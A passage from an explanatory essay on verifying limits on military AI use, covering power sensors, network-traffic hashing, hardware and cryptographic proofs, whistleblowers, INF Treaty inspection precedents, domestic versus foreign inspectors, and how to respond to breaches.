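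Sensors produce false alarms too. Kimpson's monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips, but a monitor that works on one chip may not work on a whole data centre.

### Records, special chips and cryptographic proofs

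A classifier needs complete and accurate records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, not yet built, that would sit on every data cable leading into or out of a data centre. It would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are digital fingerprints like those auditors can take of a model's weights. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would test it without showing it to the inspectors.

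That facility would also have to rerun requests to confirm that the declared model gave the recorded answers. Tiny numerical differences between runs used to cast doubt on this check, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports reproducing outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip when the tester knows the relevant settings.

When breaches are common, a small random sample of such records is likely to reveal one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, however many records there are. If only 10 in 10 million are false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a mass surveillance programme with millions of searches than a few searches for one activist.

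The device detects only what passes through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically guards the building against secret connections. In a military data centre, analysts could also work inside the monitored perimeter and leave with the results memorised.

Chips could keep the records themselves. Some chips on sale can already confirm that they started with approved software, and Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But both sides would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and might have to replace older chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider putting such chips in drones, perhaps to prove that a particular drone isn't military. They point out that if the chip only reports its use, its owner can stop the reports and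 break the commitment at any time. A chip that blocks forbidden use would be a stronger safeguard, but few commanders would accept one in a weapon, because an enemy might learn to trigger the block.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A ministry could use one to prove that a specific approved model produced a certain output while keeping its request secret. These proofs still require an enormous amount of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a conventional proof took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, though the paper proposes a much faster method. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes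 a prototype for proofs about training, which its developers tested on synthetic inputs.

The main difficulty would remain even if proofs took less computing power. A proof that the approved model answered a secret request doesn't show that the request was allowed, unless the parties can turn the rule into a test that a computer can apply. They could do that for "the model did not read the purchased location records", but hardly for "a human exercised appropriate judgment". The operator can also run forbidden work without producing any proof, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips.

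| Method | What inspectors receive | What it can establish | How it fails | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and site visits | Factory, sales and location records | How much computing power a party has | Chips sold earlier, small sites | Partial public counts |
| Satellites and electricity data | Images and power use | Where large data centres are | Sites under about 10 megawatts, concealment | Researchers use them for large sites |
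| Sensors on power cables | Electrical recordings | Whether a chip is training | Corrupted recordings, false alarms | Tests on single chips |
| Network taps and reruns | Hashes, then selected data | Whether records match the work | Work that never crosses the tap | Taps designed, exact reruns tested |
| Reporting or restricting chips | Logs from the chip | Which software and model ran | Tampering, older chips | Basic features on sale |
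| Cryptographic proofs | A proof for an output or a training run | Which model produced the output, or how training went | Work done without a proof | Prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Testimony and documents | Use, purpose and intent | Loyal insiders, false testimony | Long use in other fields |

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Only people can explain what an operation was for, and past breaches that had long been secret were exposed by people who talked. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They consider the first two relatively simple to set up, but can't say how well any of the three would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. When an army automates its desk work, fewer people are involved.

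*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to an existing legal model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter a great deal to people in security services. After the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The paper is sceptical of lie detectors. The CIA and the NSA use them on all their staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

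Testimony is weak evidence until it is checked. Vladimir Pasechnik told the truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme. A decade later, an Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The American government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up.

Technical records would make it easier to tell a truthful informant like Pasechnik from a fabricator like Curveball. If an analyst reports that her unit searched for an activist on the night of 3 March, inspectors who hold hashes of that night's traffic can demand those specific records instead of relying on luck to find 10 requests among 10 million. If the ministry can't produce data that match the hashes, that also counts against it. The records would also make a false accusation easier to disprove, which should make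 honest ministries more willing to accept such a system.

### Inspecting missiles without revealing secrets

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for letting a rival's inspectors onto military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted the missiles and watched their destruction. They could also choose a declared site to inspect, and the host then had nine hours to take them there.

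The treaty protected secrets by restricting what inspectors could look at. Escorts accompanied them and took any photographs for them. Inspectors could search only spaces large enough to hold a banned item. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the warhead and the guidance equipment, so the other side never saw either.

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what left through the gate. They could measure the canisters, X-ray part of the contents and open a few canisters each year. At former SS-20 bases, they measured neutrons from closed canisters, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single one. In each case, the two governments had found a physical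 feature that distinguished the banned missile from the permitted one, and they measured little else.

Some of these methods could also be used for AI chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a factory, and short-notice visits would make it harder to clear out a data centre before inspectors arrive. Escorting inspectors and limiting them to agreed instruments would protect secrets at these sites too.

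The rest of the method depends on features that AI lacks. Inspectors can identify a missile by its length and weight, but to identify a forbidden request to an AI model they would have to read it, and the content is what the military wants to keep secret. The INF Treaty also banned a class of weapons, so a single SS-20 found after the deadline was a violation. Armed forces will keep using language models for permitted work, so finding one on a military computer would not show a violation.

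### Foreign inspectors and cleared domestic ones

Inspectors who have to read secret requests could come from abroad or from the country's own oversight bodies. Foreign inspectors don't owe their jobs to the government they inspect, but that government has reason to suspect them of spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and military officials who want to keep inspectors out of a data centre can cite that case.

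Domestic inspectors with security clearances can see far more than foreign inspectors can. Britain has an independent commissioner, a senior judge, whose staff inspect the intelligence services. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told him it had serious problems with how it stored intercepted data. He called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". A foreign inspector would probably never have had access to those systems. But MI5 officials had known of the problems for years before they told him, and his staff had not discovered them early despite their access.

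A rival government has little reason to trust inspectors whom the other side appoints and can dismiss, as Trump dismissed his inspectors general. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that current AI commitments rely on parties to verify their own compliance, and argues that military uses need checks by several parties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also favours international inspectors, and would have an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), but the United States and China did not sign the request.

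Cleared domestic inspectors are the better choice for limits set by a country's own statutes, provided the executive cannot easily remove them. For treaties, foreign and domestic inspectors could share the work. Foreign inspectors could hold the hashes of the records and choose at random which records to examine, while domestic inspectors read the contents and report only whether each record complies. The ministry then could not alter its records unnoticed or steer inspectors away from the worst ones. The foreign side would still have to trust the domestic inspectors' reports, but it could insist on reading a few of the less sensitive records itself.

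### When inspectors find a breach

An alarm rarely proves a violation, so inspectors first have to rule out innocent explanations. They might rerun the workload, ask for the missing records and then demand access to the site in a challenge inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) includes challenge inspections in its draft treaty. A guilty government may refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the government was hiding.

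Within a country, a confirmed breach can lead to discipline, prosecution or a court order to stop, but the consequences may be mild. In 2023, a British tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years but did not order it to destroy the data.

International inspectors usually have no power to punish violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, reports violations to member governments and the UN Security Council. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so a similar arrangement for military AI would be weakest against the countries that matter most. The other parties could respond by suspending their own obligations, refusing to sell chips or publishing the evidence.

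The response to a breach should also take away what the offender gained, since a party that keeps its gains has little reason not to breach again. Nobody can confirm that the offender has deleted a secretly trained model or a database of loyalty scores, but switching off hardware is easier to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors continuously check that any chips they cannot verify stay off. A government might accept that for a research centre in peacetime, but hardly for the computers that run its air defences.

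The INF Treaty shows how slow and inconclusive verifying compliance can be, even with missiles. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile but at first gave few details, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty had a commission for discussing such disputes, but no body that could rule on them. In 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was just under the limit, but observers could not determine the range from the canister. The United States withdrew from the treaty over the breach that August, and neither country was bound by the limit any longer.
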